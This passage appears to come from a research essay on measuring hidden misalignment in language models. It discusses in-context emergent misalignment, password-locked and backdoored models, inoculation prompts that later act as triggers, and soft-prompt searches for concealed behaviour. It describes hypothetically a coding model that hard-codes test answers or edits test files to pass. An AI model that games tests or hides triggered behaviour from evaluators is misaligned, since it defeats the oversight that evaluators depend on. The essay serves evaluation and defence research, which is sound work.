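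This outcome fits the inference from prompt length fairly well. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" describes the broad fault in six words. Tan and colleagues' prompt for a model that writes subtly faulty code but is otherwise helpful is 38 words long, because it has to describe the exception. If training favored behaviors with short prompts, we would expect the broad fault to appear. But the prompts were handwritten, and nobody showed that they are the shortest possible. This explanation also came after the result, so it is weaker than a prediction would have been.

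Examples in the context can produce the same kind of misalignment without any change to the weights. Afonin and colleagues first described this effect and explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed up with a more controlled experiment in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight examples of either risky financial advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. They repeated this with ten different sets of examples.

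The model gave misaligned answers more often when the bad advice appeared as earlier answers for it to continue than when the same advice appeared as documents to consult. The difference was 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 points for sports, and the rate with documents stayed below 1%. Some of the 64 questions were close to the subject of the examples, but the effect was nearly as large without them. On 35 more distant questions, the rates were 28.6% after the finance examples and 31.4% after the sports examples.

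Eight examples are enough for a threshold of 25% on this model, but not for one of 50%. An example count alone does not show how much of the effect came from the framing. When the financial advice appeared as a log of the assistant's earlier replies, 3.9% of the answers were misaligned. Adding a short instruction to continue in the same style raised this to 52.3%. The same instruction raised the rate for documents from 0% to 68.0%.

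The count also doesn't apply to other models. Grok 4.1 showed smaller effects, of 10.9 points for financial advice and 12.5 points for false beliefs. Several other commercial and open models showed no difference between examples and documents.

These results show that both training and a few examples in a prompt can produce the same broad fault. But the fine-tuning experiment used a different model and different advice, so we can't tell from them whether a model's response to examples predicts its response to training. A direct test would be to take the models that were tested with eight examples, fine-tune them all on the same advice, and check whether those the examples affected become misaligned after less training than the others.

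### A few tokens that nobody types

A password-locked model is the hardest case for the inference. Suppose a developer trains a model to show a behavior when a prompt contains three particular random tokens, and to behave normally otherwise. The behavior's prompt complexity is then at most three tokens, because the developer has trained the model to respond to them. But the model never shows the behavior in ordinary use, and the short password is no reason to expect that further training will produce the behavior without it.

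With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token prompts, far too many to try them all. A search such as GCG can be much faster if nearly correct passwords make the behavior slightly more likely, but the exact password might be the only one that has any effect.

Description length, search cost and unprompted frequency are therefore separate quantities:

| Behavior | Description length | Search cost | Unprompted frequency |
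|---|---|---|---|
| Answering English requests in French | A few tokens | Very low, since asking works | Low |
| The password-locked behavior | At most three tokens | Up to 2 × 10¹⁵ trials | Practically zero |
| Reciting a chosen list of 1,000 random digits | Hundreds of tokens | Very low, since the prompt can quote the list | Practically zero |

Neither prompt complexity nor program length includes the work of finding the prompt or program. That is sensible for a definition of complexity, but an attacker or an evaluator also has to do that work.

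Tan and colleagues trained a model much like a password-locked one. They used 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained a special marker, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model then gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and aligned ones otherwise. They could also prevent the misaligned answers by adding an instruction to the training prompts that described the model as evil whenever a message contained "an unusual token", without naming the marker. A developer who suspects a hidden trigger in the training data can use this method, but not to find a trigger in a finished model.

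Inoculation can itself turn the training prompt into something like a password for misaligned behavior. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five sets of harmful advice, with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every example. On average, 1.2% of the models' answers were misaligned without a system prompt (a general instruction placed before the conversation), compared with 48.1% when the training prompt was restored.

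Part of that jump may be obedience, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) points out that this prompt also asks for malice outright. But GPT-4.1 models with the same kind of training were also misaligned under harmless system prompts. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back.

The forum post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues from seven setups that part of inoculation's apparent success comes from models tying what they learn to the training prompt. Rephrasing the prompt from one example to the next weakened this tie but also brought back some of the unwanted trait. Grant and colleagues also found that varying the prompt left more of the unwanted trait. Without a defense, their model scored 94.1 out of 100 for flattery after training. Single fixed prompts reduced the score to 5.6 on average, while a set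 of three alternating prompts reduced it only to 41.1.

The wording of a prompt is a poor predictor of whether it will bring out a suppressed trait. Kwon and colleagues compared how often a trait appeared under each of many prompts with that prompt's similarity to the training prompt. For a habit of writing in capitals, similarity of meaning had a slightly negative rank correlation with the trait's rate. Similarity between the model's internal activations predicted the rate much better. Its correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for capitals on two sizes of Qwen, and 0.89 and 0.77 for misalignment. Activation similarity could guide a search for triggers, but computing it requires the training prompt or the training examples, and an outside evaluator usually has neither.

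### From a behavior to an objective

A model that misbehaves under a prompt does not necessarily have a harmful objective. An objective is a goal that the model keeps pursuing as circumstances change, by different means if necessary. Suppose a prompt makes a coding model hard-code the expected answers to its tests. The model might be pursuing the goal of passing the tests, repeating a habit from its training data, or just following instructions.

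To tell whether a model aims to pass the tests or only has a habit of hard-coding, evaluators could remove the prompt and make hard-coding impossible. A model that aims to pass the tests would probably try another way, such as editing the test file. A model that only has the habit would be more likely to write an ordinary solution. Evaluators should repeat this in unfamiliar settings and in cases where passing the tests conflicts with an explicit instruction. The inputs have to include situations that call for different actions, and the score has to measure the outcome the model works toward rather than one particular action.

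Misbehavior that looks broad can be a narrow habit. *ContextLift* (2026) examines models trained on bad security, legal or medical advice. The test questions were on general subjects but mentioned the training topic in passing. After a countermeasure, most of the remaining misaligned answers responded to that mention instead of the question, with the kind of bad advice the models were trained on (74% for security, 89% for legal and 90% for medical advice). This doesn't explain every case, because with a simpler countermeasure the models still gave misaligned answers to between 17.0% and 52.4% of the requests that were clearly not about the topic.

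Liu and colleagues' results also fit imitation better than a lasting objective, since the same harmful advice had almost no effect when it appeared as documents. A trained objective has to guide the model even when nobody mentions it, so a short prompt that states a goal shows only that the model can act on the goal when told to.

### Using prompt length in safety evaluations

Nordby proposes tracking dangerous capabilities with trained soft prompts, which requires access to the model's weights and input embeddings. The method therefore suits developers and authorized evaluators but is of little use to ordinary attackers.

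A fall in prompt length from one model version to the next could be a useful warning. If the shortest known prompt for a dangerous task drops from 20 tokens to 8, more people are likely to find one that works. But the fall could have other causes, such as a luckier search, a change of template, or generally better instruction following. Post-training also shortens the prompts needed for many useful tasks.

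Evaluators can check for some of these causes with little work. They can run the new 8-token prompt on the old model. If it works there too, the old model never needed 20 tokens. They can also compare the two models' prompt lengths on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, using the same search budget. If those prompts shorten just as much, the new model has probably become easier to instruct in general. That may still be dangerous, but it isn't evidence that training favored the harmful behavior in particular.

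A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret than one that succeeds. The gradient shows how the loss responds to small changes in the input, and an input that unlocks the behavior may be far from anywhere the search goes. Several of Nordby's own runs failed to find good prompts even for simple tasks that involved no hidden behavior. Nordby's argument that the workings of a model trained by gradient descent can't stay hidden from soft prompts, because the same kind of gradient trained the model, is therefore too strong.

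Evaluators can measure how often their search misses something. They could train copies of a model with hidden passwords, give the copies to a team that doesn't know them, and count how many the team unlocks. Suppose the evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model hides a dangerous behavior. If the team unlocks 60% of the test copies and then finds nothing in the new model, that estimate should fall to about 4%. If the team unlocks only 5% of the copies, finding nothing should lower the estimate only to 9.5%.

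This calculation assumes that a real hidden behavior is as easy to find as the planted ones, which may not be true, and that the search doesn't raise false alarms. A single trained vector can carry thousands of bits, so a soft prompt may supply part of the behavior itself. Running the same search on a similar model that never had the dangerous training would help show how often that happens.
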